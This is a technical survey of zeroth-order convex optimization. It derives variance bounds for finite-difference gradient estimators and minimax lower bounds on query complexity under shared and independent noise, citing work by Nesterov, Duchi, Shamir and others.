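The function f(x) = ‖x‖ has a single kink, at its minimizer x = 0, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. It is easiest to analyze with a random unit vector s in place of the Gaussian u. The one-sided estimator is then

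ĝ = (d/μ)(f(x + μs) − f(x)) s,

where the factor d makes up for the shorter direction vector, and μ is now the exact length of the probe.

At x = 0 the two values are μ and 0, whatever the direction. Every estimate is therefore d·s, a vector of length d, and the second moment is d². With a million variables, each estimate has length one million, whereas the root-mean-square length on a linear function with the same Lipschitz constant would be 1,000. The estimates at zero average to the correct gradient, the zero vector, but each one is a long vector in a random direction. Nesterov mentioned this function in 2011 as evidence that the bound on the second moment could not be much better.

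The symmetric estimator uses x + μs and x − μs:

ĝ = (d/(2μ))(f(x + μs) − f(x − μs)) s.

At x = 0 both values are μ, so the estimate is exactly zero for every s.

Shortening the probe doesn't help the one-sided estimator at the kink itself, because μ cancels. It only shrinks the region around the kink where the estimates are too long. When the distance r from the kink is much greater than μ, the second moment is approximately d + d²μ²/(4r²). This is twice its normal value, d, at r = μ√d/2, which is 500 probe lengths for a million variables.

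We can locate the excess exactly. Let m be the average of f over the sphere of radius μ around x. For any function, the second moment of the one-sided estimator is

(d²/μ²) [Var f(x + μs) + (m − f(x))²].

The variance measures how much f varies over the sphere. The other term is the squared gap between the average of f on the sphere and its value at the centre. For an L-smooth function this gap is at most Lμ²/2, so the term adds at most d²L²μ²/4 to the second moment, and this bound vanishes as μ shrinks. For the norm at zero, the variance is zero and the gap is μ, so the whole d² comes from the gap.

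This example concerns only a single estimate. It does not prove that a complete run of the one-sided method needs d² steps, because a step from the kink moves the iterate away from it. With step size R/(G√(dk)), which suits a second moment of dG², one step from the minimizer of G‖x‖ raises the function by GR√(d/k). That is no more than the error expected after k steps if the number of steps needed grows in proportion to d. However, the standard proof needs a bound on the second moment at every point the method might visit, and for the one-sided estimator that bound must be of order d².

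### Moving the probe away from kinks

Duchi and colleagues had reason to suspect that kinks add little difficulty. In their theorem for smooth functions, the smoothness constant L does not affect the leading term, because a smaller μ can compensate for a larger L. A function with a slightly rounded kink is smooth with a very large L, so it should be about as easy to optimize as any other smooth function.

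Their solution was to shift the base point at random before taking the difference. The method draws two independent random vectors v and u and computes

ĝ = (f(x + μ₁v + μ₂u) − f(x + μ₁v))/μ₂ · u,

where μ₂ is much smaller than μ₁. This still takes two queries, but neither of them is at x. The larger shift μ₁v makes it unlikely that the base point lies close to a kink compared with the length of the probe μ₂u. In the norm example, the shifted base point is typically μ₁√d from the kink and the probe has a length of about μ₂√d. Duchi and colleagues set μ₁ proportional to R/t and μ₂ to R/(d²t²) at step t, so the base point is about d²t probe lengths away.

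The average of this estimate is close to the gradient of f smoothed at scale μ₁, and its second moment is at most a constant times

G²d(d√(μ₂/μ₁) + 1 + log d).

With the chosen ratio, the first term in the brackets is at most one. The error after k steps is then of order GR√(d log(2d))/√k, apart from terms that shrink faster, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d log(2d)G²R²/ε² steps. For a million variables, log(2d) is about 14.5.

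Duchi and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to remove the logarithm. It arises because their proof splits the draws of u into two groups. For typical draws, f at the probed point lies within about Gμ₂√(log d) of its average over u. For the remaining draws, the proof uses the crude bound Gμ₂‖u‖, and the width √(log d) makes these draws rare enough that the crude bound does not change the order of the result. The split is unnecessary because the probability of a large deviation falls so quickly that integrating over all deviations gives a mean squared deviation of order G²μ₂², with no logarithm. The estimator with two perturbations therefore also has a second moment of order dG².

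The method's very short probe is a practical drawback. With a million variables, G = R = 1, and proportionality constants of one, μ₂ is 10⁻¹⁶ by step 100. The two function values then typically differ by no more than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

### Shamir's proof

Shamir used the symmetric estimator with a random unit vector. Agarwal and colleagues had already used this estimator, and Nesterov's 2011 paper lists a Gaussian version. Shamir's contribution was to show that the estimator's second moment is of order dG² for every G-Lipschitz function.

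As with Gaussian directions, the mean of the estimator is the gradient of a smoothed function f_μ. Here f_μ(x) is the average of f over the ball of radius μ around x. (Shamir's lemma defines f_μ as an average over the sphere, but its gradient formula holds for the average over the ball.) If f is convex, f_μ lies between f and f + Gμ.

For the second moment, start from the squared length of one estimate. Since s has length one, this is

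‖ĝ‖² = (d²/(4μ²)) (f(x + μs) − f(x − μs))².

Subtracting the same number from both values leaves their difference unchanged. Choose the average m of f over the sphere, and write a = f(x + μs) − m and b = f(x − μs) − m. The squared difference (a − b)² is at most 2a² + 2b². By symmetry a² and b² have the same mean, so

E‖ĝ‖² ≤ (d²/μ²) Var f(x + μs).

This is the formula for the one-sided estimator without the term for the gap between the sphere and its centre. The symmetric estimator's second moment is therefore no larger than the one-sided estimator's for any function and any μ.

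We still need to bound the variance. In high dimension, a Lipschitz function is nearly constant over most of a sphere, so f is usually much closer to m than Gμ, the limit set by the Lipschitz property alone. Using that limit would again give d²G². For example, a linear function with slope G can change by 2Gμ between opposite points of the sphere, but a random direction is almost perpendicular to the slope, so the variance is only G²μ²/d. With a million variables, the typical deviation from the average is Gμ/1,000.

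The same holds for every Lipschitz function, with or without kinks. A standard theorem on concentration of measure states that the probability of a deviation larger than t is at most

2 exp(−c′dt²/(Gμ)²)

for some numerical constant c′. Integrating this probability over all values of t² gives a variance of at most 2G²μ²/(c′d). Inserting this into the bound on the second moment cancels μ² and one factor of d, leaving

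E‖ĝ‖² ≤ (2/c′) dG².

Shamir bounds the fourth power of the deviation instead of the square because the theorem also covers non-Euclidean distances. For Euclidean distance, bounding the variance is enough.

*Adaptive two-points zero-order accelerated methods for stochastic convex optimization problems* (Dorn, Osmanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof with an explicit constant. It uses the spherical Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function on the unit sphere by its mean squared slope along the sphere divided by d − 1. The resulting second moment is at most d²G²/(d − 1) for d ≥ 2. For d = 1,000 this bound is about 1,001G², while a linear function with slope G gives exactly 1,000G², so kinks can add only about a tenth of a percent to the worst case. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) still uses a looser bound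 of 16√(2π)dG², which is about forty times larger.

With S = d²G²/(d − 1), the argument for subgradient descent bounds the average error by GRd/√((d − 1)k) + Gμ. The next table compares the bounds for G = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000. In the one-sided and symmetric rows, half of ε is set aside for smoothing.

| Estimate | Second moment at most | Steps for error ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True subgradient | G² | G²R²/ε² | 10,000 |
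| Exact directional derivative, Nesterov | (d + 4)G² | (d + 4)G²R²/ε² | 10 million |
| One-sided difference, Nesterov | (d + 4)²G² | 4(d + 4)²G²R²/ε² | 40 billion |
| Two perturbations, Duchi and colleagues | order d log(2d)G² | order d log(2d)G²R²/ε² | constant not specified |
| Symmetric difference, with the constant of Dorn and colleagues | d²G²/(d − 1) | 4d²G²R²/((d − 1)ε²) | 40 million |

If the function values are exact, a smaller μ makes the smoothing error negligible and reduces the last figure to about 10 million steps. Finite differences then match exact directional derivatives.

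### What the theorem assumes

Shamir's theorem covers a more general problem, in which an adversary may choose a new convex function at every step. The method picks a point, receives two values of the current function, and pays the current function's value at the point it picked. The theorem bounds the average regret, meaning the average amount paid minus the average that the best fixed point would have paid. In the Euclidean case the assumptions are that the allowed region is closed, convex and contained in a ball of radius R, and that every function is convex and G-Lipschitz. With step size R/(G√(dk)) and μ at most R√(d/k), the average regret after k steps is at most

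cGR√(d/k),

where c is a numerical constant.

If the functions are independent random samples of a single objective, the same bound applies to the expected error at the average of the visited points. The bound therefore covers shared-noise pairs, and also exact values, which are the special case with no noise. For shared-noise pairs, Duchi and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order, so no method can improve on Shamir's by more than a constant factor.

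μ can be much larger here than in the method with two perturbations. With a million variables and 100 million steps, it can be as large as 0.1R. The second moment does not depend on μ, so only the smoothing error limits how large μ can be.

Shamir also assumes that the method may query points up to a distance μ outside the allowed region. This is a restriction if the function has no value there, as with pixel intensities that must lie between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to run the method on a slightly smaller copy of the region, so that every query stays inside the original. For pixel intensities, keeping each one between μ and 1 − μ would be enough. The smaller region may exclude the minimizer, but the Lipschitz property limits the resulting error, which vanishes as μ shrinks.

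Akhavan, Pontil and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A gradient estimator via L1-randomization for online zero-order optimization* that neither Duchi and colleagues nor Shamir specified the leading constant for functions with kinks. They proved a bound of 11.9·GR√(d/k) on a ball for a different symmetric estimator. It draws the probe direction z from the vectors whose entries have absolute values that add up to one, and multiplies the difference in function values by the signs of z instead of by z. Every entry of the estimate then has the same magnitude, so storing the estimate takes one number and d signs. For a million variables, the signs take 125 kilobytes, compared with eight megabytes for a vector in double precision. Akhavan and colleagues also gave a version that does not require knowing G or the number of steps in advance, with a constant of 110.6.

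Acceleration allows many queries to run in parallel here, but it does not reduce their total number. Even if f has kinks, the gradient of the smoothed function f_μ changes at a rate of at most √d·G/μ. An accelerated method can therefore minimize f_μ with μ = ε/(2G), averaging many symmetric estimates at each update. Dorn and colleagues put the number of successive updates at order d^(1/4)GR/ε, up to logarithmic factors, while the total number of pairs remains of order dG²R²/ε². In the example with 1,000 variables and ε = 0.01, that is about 560 updates with some 18,000 pairs each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

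## Can any method avoid the factor d when it sees noisy pairs of values?

Shamir's method queries random points and needs on the order of dG²R²/ε² pairs of values, while subgradient descent needs G²R²/ε² steps. Duchi and colleagues proved in 2014 that no method using shared-noise pairs can avoid most of the factor d, even if it uses all earlier values to choose its next points. When ε is below GR/24, every method needs on the order of dG²R²/ε² pairs for some function. The functions in the proof are linear, so they have no kinks or curvature, and the difficulty comes from noise alone.

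### The setting and the upper bound

The objective f(x) = E[F(x; ξ)] is an average over random samples ξ, such as MeZO's batches of training examples. At each step, the method picks two points x and y and receives the values F(x; ξ) and F(y; ξ) for the same fresh sample ξ. After k pairs, it returns a point x̂.

The constant G now limits the slopes of the samples, with the mean of ‖∇F(x; ξ)‖² at most G² at every x. This mean includes the noise, so the gradient of f itself can be much smaller than G.

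For smooth samples, Duchi and colleagues analyzed the one-sided two-point estimator with random directions of length √d. Their step size shrinks as 1/√t and their smoothing radius as 1/t, so the method doesn't need to know k in advance. If no allowed point is farther than R from the minimizer, the average of the visited points has an expected error of at most

2RG√d/√k,

apart from terms that shrink roughly as 1/k. This amounts to 4dG²R²/ε² pairs. If k is known, a fixed step size and a very short probe remove the factor of two from the error. The second moment is then at most dG², and the argument for subgradient descent gives GR√d/√k.

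### Hiding the minimizer behind d signs

To prove the lower bound, we construct a family of functions whose minimizers are hard to tell apart. Flip a fair coin for each variable and record the results as a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1. The method does not know v. Each sample is a linear function F(x; a) = ⟨a, x⟩ with

a = δv + σζ,

where ζ is a standard Gaussian vector. The number δ sets the strength of the signal and σ the strength of the noise. The noise averages to zero, so the objective is f(x) = δ⟨v, x⟩. On a ball of radius R around the origin, its minimizer is −Rv/√d and its minimum is −δR√d.

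Finding the minimizer therefore means finding the signs. The proof shows that every wrong sign adds to the error, and that too few pairs leave many signs wrong.

Call coordinate j of a point x wrong if it does not have the sign −v_j, and suppose that w coordinates are wrong. These cannot lower f below zero. The other d − w coordinates can lower it by at most δR√(d − w), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error is therefore at least

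δR(√d − √(d − w)) ≥ w · δR/(2√d).

Each wrong sign adds at least δR/(2√d) to the error. The error for the worst v is at least the average error over all v, so it is enough to lower-bound the expected number of wrong signs when v is random.

### How much does one pair reveal?

Suppose the method queries x and y. It receives ⟨a, x⟩ and ⟨a, y⟩, which together form a Gaussian vector with two entries. The mean of this vector is δ(⟨v, x⟩, ⟨v, y⟩), and its covariance matrix is σ²M, where

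M = [ ‖x‖², ⟨x, y⟩ ; ⟨x, y⟩, ‖y‖² ].

Flipping the sign v_j moves the mean by 2δp_j, where p_j = (x_j, y_j) contains the jth coordinates of the two points. The noise makes this shift hard to see. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions, equals half the squared shift in units of the noise:

2(δ²/σ²) · p_jᵀM⁻¹p_j.

The part that the method controls through its choice of points is I_j = p_jᵀM⁻¹p_j. It can make I_j large for a few coordinates. For example, querying one unit along the first axis and one unit along the second gives I₁ = I₂ = 1, but I_j = 0 for every other coordinate. Probing in a random direction gives a little information about every sign.

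The total is the same either way. M is the sum of the matrices p_jp_jᵀ over all coordinates, so

I₁ + … + I_d = trace(M⁻¹M) = trace of the 2 × 2 identity matrix = 2.

(If x and y lie on one line through the origin, M has no inverse. One value is then a multiple of the other, and the total is at most 1.)

Moving the points closer together doesn't help. The difference between the values at x and x + μu is μ⟨a, u⟩, and dividing by μ gives ⟨a, u⟩, whose signal-to-noise ratio doesn't depend on μ. Choosing points in response to earlier values doesn't help either, because every possible pair gives at most two units of information in total about the d signs. After k pairs, the average information per sign is therefore at most 2k/d units.

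A first-order method receives the sample's gradient, which is the whole vector a, so it gets one unit about every sign, or d units in total. The factor of order d between the two kinds of method is the ratio of d to 2.

### From information to error

Let T_j be the total variation distance between the distributions of all k pairs for v_j = +1 and v_j = −1. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Any rule for guessing v_j is wrong with probability at least (1 − T_j)/2. Pinsker's inequality says that T_j² is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the sum of all T_j² is at most 2kδ²/σ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of wrong signs is then at least

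(d/2) · (1 − √(2kδ²/(dσ²))).

It remains to choose δ and σ. For k ≥ d, Duchi and colleagues took σ² = 8G²/(9d) and δ² = G²/(9k). These choices keep the mean of ‖a‖² below G² and make the square root equal to one half. At least a quarter of the signs are then wrong on average, which gives an error of at least

(d/4) · δR/(2√d) = GR√d/(24√k).

For k < d, the proof hides only k signs and sets the remaining entries of a to zero. The same calculation with k in place of d gives GR/24. The two cases together are Proposition 1 of the paper for the Euclidean ball:

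minimax error ≥ (GR/(24√k)) · min(√d, √k).

The full proposition covers every region of the form |x₁|^q + … + |x_d|^q ≤ R^q with q ≥ 1. Its bound is

(1/12)(1 − 1/q)(GR/√k) · min(d^(1−1/q), k^(1−1/q)),

and q = 2 is the Euclidean ball.

For example, let G = R = 1, d = 10,000 and k = 1,000,000. The signal in each coordinate is then δ ≈ 0.00033 and the noise is σ ≈ 0.0094, about 28 times larger. Suppose the method observes two coordinates of a at a time and divides its pairs evenly among them. It observes each coordinate 200 times, and averaging reduces the noise to twice the signal, so the method still guesses about 31 percent of the signs wrong. The theorem shows that no strategy can reduce this below 25 percent, so the error is at least 0.0042. With gradients, the method would observe each coordinate a million times, and the signal would be about 35 times larger than the noise left after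 averaging.

For ε up to GR/24, solving the bound for k gives at least

dG²R²/(576ε²)

pairs. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 17,400 pairs, while the upper bound with a fixed step size is 10 million. The theory therefore fixes how the cost grows with d and ε, but it leaves a factor of 576 between the constants.

*Finite Sample Convergence Rates of Zero-Order Stochastic Optimization Methods*, a 2012 conference paper by Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, had already stated the Euclidean lower bound, but its proof contained errors that the 2014 version corrected with a different argument. The older proof used a large set of well-separated vectors instead of all sign vectors, and bounded the probability that a method identifies the right one. It computed the information in each pair as if v were independent of the query points, which fails once the method chooses points based on earlier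 values. The correction left the Euclidean rate unchanged but weakened the bound for the ℓ1 ball, discussed below, by a factor of √log(3d).

### Large errors and small noise

The theorem gives no lower limit on the number of pairs if the allowed error ε exceeds GR/24. With G = R = 1 and d = 1,000, the lower limit is 1,085 pairs for ε = 0.04, but there is none for ε = 0.05.

Even a rough answer takes on the order of d queries, which a simpler argument shows. Consider a linear function without noise, whose gradient has length G and a uniformly random direction. The first m queries reveal the gradient's components along at most m perpendicular directions, which on average contain at most m/d of its squared length. The expected error of the best point the method can return is therefore at least GR(1 − √(m/d)), so getting below GR/2 takes at least d/4 queries. This argument doesn't give the factor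 1/ε².

The theorem also concerns very noisy problems. In the hard example for G = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the true gradient has length 0.08, while the noise in each sample's gradient typically has length 0.94. With this much noise, even a method that sees gradients needs many samples. If a practical problem has much less noise, G overstates its difficulty, and the problem may need fewer queries than the lower bound.

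Prokhorov, Chebykin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Approaches is a Key to an Efficient Interaction with Markovian Stochasticity*, separated the two sources of cost for smooth, λ-strongly convex functions. Let σ_g² bound the squared distance between a sample's gradient and the true gradient, and let ε now be the target for the expected squared distance to the minimizer. For independent samples, their method needs on the order of

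d√(L/λ) log(1/ε) + dσ_g²/(λ²ε)

pairs, up to further logarithmic factors. The second term disappears without noise, and the first remains.

They also extended the hidden-sign argument to this class by adding the same quadratic to every function. With f(x) = λ‖x‖²/2 + δ⟨v, x⟩, the minimizer is −δv/λ, and each wrong sign adds at least δ²/λ² to the squared distance. The quadratic is known in advance, so it provides no information about v, and a pair still gives at most two units of information. Repeating the steps above gives a lower bound of dσ_g²/(32λ²ε) pairs. The number of noisy pairs needed therefore still has a factor of d, even with strong convexity.

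### More than two values per sample

A method may be able to evaluate the same sample at m points instead of two. The matrix M then has m rows and columns, and the trace is at most m. For k ≥ d samples, Duchi and colleagues obtained a lower bound on the Euclidean ball of

GR√d/(20√(mk)).

The error falls as √(d/m)/√k, where m is the number of values per sample and k is the number of samples, so seeing more values per sample reduces the number of samples needed. But the bound depends on m and k only through their product, the total number of queries. Reaching error ε takes at least dG²R²/(400ε²) queries, no matter how the method divides them among samples.

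The matching method averages several two-point estimates from the same sample, each with its own random direction. With r directions, the second moment of the averaged estimate falls from dG² to (1 + (d − 1)/r)G² as the probe length goes to zero. The number of samples falls in the same proportion, but each sample takes r + 1 queries. The next table applies this to G = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, using the upper bound for a fixed step size.

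| Directions per sample | Samples | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 20.0 million |
| 10 | 1,009,000 | 11.1 million |
| 100 | 109,900 | 11.1 million |
| 1,000 | 19,990 | 20.0 million |

Using 100 directions instead of one reduces the number of samples by a factor of 91, but the number of queries by less than half. As with exact values, most of the saving in queries comes from sharing the query at x, and independent directions overlap when there are many of them. Using the 1,000 coordinate directions would take 10,000 samples and about 10 million queries. For functions with kinks, Shamir noted that averaging symmetric estimates gives the same dependence on d and the number of values per sample.

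Batching is therefore useful when samples are scarce or when many queries can run at the same time, but it saves little total work if each query takes a fixed amount. Duchi and colleagues similarly concluded that gradient methods and function-value methods take about the same total work if computing a gradient takes as much work as d function values, and that gradients are more efficient if they take much less.

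Repeated samples can have the same effect as batching. Prokhorov and colleagues studied samples that form a Markov chain, where each sample depends on the previous one. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which a new sample is nearly independent of the current one. For example, a sample may stay the same for τ steps on average and then change completely. A first-order method then keeps receiving the same gradient, so it needs τ times as many steps to average out the noise. A zeroth-order method can use the repetitions to probe new directions.

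Prokhorov and colleagues proved that the noise term grows only as d + τ, not dτ. With d = 1,000 and τ = 100, this is 1,100 instead of 100,000. The factor for a first-order method is 100, so the zeroth-order method needs about 11 times as many steps, not 1,000 times. A lower bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the rate is essentially the best possible. In simulations on a quadratic function with a slowly changing linear noise term, the error also grew linearly in both d and τ when noise dominated.

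### Does another geometry help?

The bounds so far use Euclidean length to measure both the allowed region and the slopes. For gradient methods, measuring length differently can nearly remove the dependence on dimension. The standard example is the ℓ1 ball, the set of points with |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ R. It includes the simplex, where the variables are nonnegative weights that add up to one.

It is then natural to limit the size of the largest partial derivative, so let G² bound the mean square of the largest entry of a sample's gradient. This is a weak assumption, because it allows the gradient's Euclidean length to be as large as G√d. Even so, a first-order method called mirror descent has an error of order GR√(log d)/√k. It replaces the squared Euclidean distance with a measure of distance that suits the region. On the simplex, one version multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on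 its partial derivative, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The number of steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to log d, which is about 14 for a million variables.

The factor d returns with pairs of values. Duchi and colleagues combined mirror descent with directions u whose entries are random signs. If g is the sample's gradient, every entry of the estimate ⟨g, u⟩u has magnitude |⟨g, u⟩|, whose mean square is ‖g‖² and can be as large as dG². The resulting error for smooth samples is of order GR√(d log(2d))/√k.

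Their lower bound hides a single coordinate instead of d signs. The objective is δx_j or −δx_j for an unknown j, so the minimizer is one of the 2d corners of the ℓ1 ball. A wrong sign in coordinate j costs at least δR. Each pair still reveals at most two units of information over all coordinates, so a randomly chosen coordinate receives at most 2/d on average. The largest of d Gaussian noise terms grows with log d, and keeping it below the limit on slopes costs the bound a logarithm. For k ≥ d, the minimax error is at least

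GR√d/(24√(k log(3d))).

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log d in the error, or log² d in the number of pairs. For a million variables and up to constants, the number of pairs needed is between 67,000 and 14.5 million times G²R²/ε², while mirror descent with gradients needs about 14 times G²R²/ε² gradients. For functions with kinks on the simplex, Shamir's error bound is larger than the upper bound above by another factor of order √log d. Akhavan and colleagues removed this factor with their ℓ1 estimator.

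The ratio is also unchanged when each variable must lie between −R and R, as with pixel intensities. The corners of this box are R√d from the centre, so the error of both kinds of method grows by an extra factor of √d if G limits the Euclidean length of the gradient. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, proved that first-order methods cannot improve on order GR√d/√k on the box. With pairs, the minimax error is of order GRd/√k for k ≥ d, by Proposition 1 with q = ∞ and the matching upper bound. Methods that use pairs therefore still need more steps by a factor of order d.

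The factor d disappears when the region is the ℓ1 ball but G limits the Euclidean length of the gradient, because ‖g‖² in the calculation for random signs is then at most G² instead of dG². Akhavan and colleagues proved an error of order G√(log d)/√k for the simplex under this assumption, even for functions with kinks. This is consistent with Proposition 1, whose factor 1 − 1/q is zero for q = 1. But the assumption is much stronger, since it prevents all d partial derivatives from being large at once. If they all have the same size, each can be at most G/√d.

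## Why does the cost rise to d² when every value has its own noise?

When the two values in a pair share the same noise, the number of queries grows in proportion to d. If each value has its own noise, such as fresh random noise that a classifier adds to its scores, the errors do not cancel when the values are subtracted, and dividing by a small μ magnifies them. The number of queries then usually grows at least as fast as d².

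In this section, a query at x returns f(x) + ξ, where the errors ξ are independent and have mean zero and variance σ². T is the total number of queries.

### Balancing noise against smoothing

The symmetric two-point estimator along a random unit vector s becomes

ĝ = (d/(2μ)) (f(x + μs) − f(x − μs) + ξ₁ − ξ₂) s.

The variance of ξ₁ − ξ₂ is 2σ², so the noise adds d²σ²/(2μ²) to the second moment. For any μ, the true difference still contributes only about dG², because the slope along a random direction is typically no more than G/√d, whereas the noise is equally large in every direction.

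A longer probe reduces the noise term, but it also smooths f more, which raises it by up to Gμ. Suppose that f is convex and G-Lipschitz and that noise dominates the second moment. With T/2 pairs, the argument for subgradient descent bounds the average error by

dσR/(μ√T) + Gμ.

The two terms are equal when μ² = dσR/(G√T), and their sum is then 2√(dσGR)/T^(1/4). Reaching error ε therefore takes

T = 16d²σ²G²R²/ε⁴

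queries, with μ = ε/(2G). For G = R = σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, the probe length is 0.005. The noise part of each estimate then has a typical length of 141,000, compared with about 32 for the part that comes from f. The bound is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ queries, whereas 20 million are enough with shared-noise pairs.

Measuring one partial derivative at a time doesn't avoid the d² cost. Each symmetric difference along a coordinate has variance σ²/(2μ²), so a full set of d differences takes 2d queries and has a total variance of dσ²/(2μ²). Averaging d random estimates also takes 2d queries and leaves the same amount of noise. To keep the total squared error of the gradient below e², each of the d partial derivatives needs a variance of at most e²/d. That takes dσ²/(2μ²e²) pairs of queries per derivative, or d²σ²/(2μ²e²) pairs in total.

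If f is also L-smooth, smoothing raises it by at most Lμ²/2, so the method can use longer probes. The same calculation then shows that it needs on the order of d²σ²LR²/ε³ function evaluations, which improves the power of ε but leaves the d² unchanged.

### Estimating a gradient from a single value

If noise survives the subtraction anyway, the second value may not be worth having. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, studied a problem in which the function changes after every query, so a second value of the same function is never available. Their one-point estimator is

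ĝ = (d/μ) (f(x + μs) + ξ) s.

The one-point estimator has the same mean as the two-point estimator. Its second moment is d²/μ² times the sum of σ² and the mean of f² over the sphere of radius μ around x. A second function value would remove only the part due to f. If f is no larger than the noise, both estimators have second moments of the same order.

In *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, Rajaraman and Han (2026) give the resulting total regret on the Euclidean unit ball as order √d·n^(3/4) after n rounds. The average regret per round is therefore of order √d/n^(1/4), which falls to ε after order d²/ε⁴ rounds. This matches the calculation for pairs.

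### Lower bounds for strongly convex functions

Strong convexity considerably reduces the number of queries needed, but not to the level of gradient methods. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that on smooth, strongly convex functions every method has a worst-case error of at least order σ√(d/T) after T queries, when T is large. Reaching error ε therefore takes at least order dσ²/ε² queries. With noisy gradients, the error on these functions falls as 1/T, so reaching ε takes order 1/ε steps. Replacing gradients with independently noisy values worsens the dependence on ε as well as on d.

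They also proposed a coordinate-descent method that only needs noisy answers about which of two points has the lower value. Its error is of order σ√(d³/T), up to logarithmic factors. These two results left the power of d in the number of queries between one and three.

Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, settled the power at two. For noise of unit variance, some smooth, strongly convex function forces an error of at least

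0.004 min{1, d/√T}.

Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao had already proved an upper bound of order d/√T on the error in 2010, so the cost for this class is of order d²/ε². *Gradient-free optimization of highly smooth functions* (Akhavan, Chzhen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best possible error also scales as 1/λ, where λ is the strong convexity constant.

Shamir's hard functions hide d signs, like the linear functions used for shared-noise pairs. For signs v_j = ±1 and a small number δ, they are

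f(x) = ‖x‖² − Σ δv_j x_j/(1 + (x_j/δ)²).

Near zero, the function tilts slightly along each coordinate x_j, in a direction set by the sign v_j. Farther from zero, the denominator makes this tilt fade. Flipping v_j changes the function by 2δ|x_j|/(1 + (x_j/δ)²), which is at most δ² everywhere. One query therefore provides at most order δ⁴ of information about any one sign, and T queries provide at most order Tδ⁴. If δ² is a small multiple of 1/√T, a constant fraction of the signs remain uncertain. Each wrong sign adds order δ² to the error, so the total error is of order dδ², or d/√T.

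### Why quadratic functions are easier

The denominator in Shamir's construction is needed because, without it, the tilt would be easier to detect far from the minimizer. For the quadratic function ‖x‖²/2 − δ⟨v, x⟩, flipping the sign of v_j changes the value at x by 2δ|x_j|, which is of order δ² near the minimizer but of order δ at a distance of one.

Long probes also work for estimating the gradient of a quadratic function, because smoothing does not bias the estimate. The method can keep the probe at a fixed length r, and strong convexity then gives an error that falls as 1/T. Shamir proved an upper bound of about

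30(B + 1)⁴ d²/(λr²T),

where B bounds the distance of the minimizer from the origin and the matrix and vector that define the quadratic have norm at most one. A lower bound of 0.01 min{1, d²/T} shows that the dependence on d and T is optimal. The cost for quadratic functions is therefore of order d²/ε, still with a factor of d².

Shamir's upper bound of order d²/T for quadratic functions seems to contradict the lower bound of order √(d/T) from Jamieson and colleagues, whose hard functions are also quadratic. The lower bound is larger than the upper bound once T exceeds order d³.

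The two results assume different regions. Jamieson and colleagues use the functions (λ/2)‖x − δω‖², where ω is a hidden vector of signs, and only allow queries inside the box |x_j| ≤ δ. To make the functions hard to tell apart, they choose δ proportional to (dT)^(−1/4), so the box shrinks as the number of queries T grows, and no method can make a long probe inside it. In Shamir's theorem, r stays fixed as T grows, either because the minimizer is at least r from the boundary or because the method may query up to r outside the region. Setting r to order (dT)^(−1/4) in the upper bound gives order d^(5/2)/√T, so the two results no longer contradict each other.

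The lower bounds in the two papers are compatible, because d/√T is a stronger bound than √(d/T) for smooth, strongly convex functions.

The d² cost also depends on Shamir's noise model, in which the variance may grow as ‖x‖² far from the origin. If the variance were constant everywhere, a method could query a quadratic function at very distant points, where the signal is much larger than the noise, and recover its coefficients almost exactly.

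The number of queries can fall further when the noise has a more specific structure. In ridge regression, for example, a method may receive the squared prediction error on one randomly drawn data point, plus a known penalty. Shamir showed that the error after T queries is of order d/T if the data vectors have bounded length and the method can query up to √d away from its current point. Reaching error ε therefore takes order d/ε queries, even though every value comes from a new data point.

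However, distant queries are a poor choice if the function's value at every queried point also counts toward the method's loss. For quadratic functions, the average regret is of order d/√T rather than d²/T.

### The price of one value per sample

Duchi and colleagues extended Shamir's lower bound to functions with kinks. Their Proposition 3 covers methods that see only one value of each random sample F(x; ξ), with variance at most σ². The hard samples are sums of absolute values, c₁‖x − c₂ξ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries and c₁ and c₂ are constants. On the Euclidean ball, the minimax error is at least

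¼ min{dσ/√T, GR}.

For ε below GR/4, every method therefore needs at least

d²σ²/(16ε²)

queries on some function in the class. With G = R = σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, this is 625 million queries. A second value from each sample would reduce the cost to at most 20 million.

For linear samples, though, Duchi and colleagues note that one value per sample is nearly as good as two. This is because the noise in each value shrinks as d grows. In the linear example for shared-noise pairs, each coordinate of a sample's gradient has noise of order G/√d, so the value at a point of length R has noise of order only GR/√d. Substituting this for σ turns d²σ²/ε² into dG²R²/ε², the same order as with pairs. Independent noise adds an extra factor of d only if the error in each value stays the same size as d grows.

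### General convex functions can cost more than d²

For convex Lipschitz functions that need not be strongly convex, there was a large gap between the lower bound of order d²/ε² and the cost of order d²/ε⁴ for the simple smoothing method. Rajaraman and Han proved in July 2026 that the smoothing method is optimal for moderate accuracy. With G = R = σ = 1, the lower bound is of order

- d²/ε⁴ if ε is at least d^(−1/4)
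- d^(5/2)/ε² if ε is smaller.

For a million variables, the boundary is at ε ≈ 0.03. For smaller errors, the best known regret bound on the ball gives a cost of order d³/ε², up to logarithms and lower-order terms, so the correct power of d is between 2.5 and 3.

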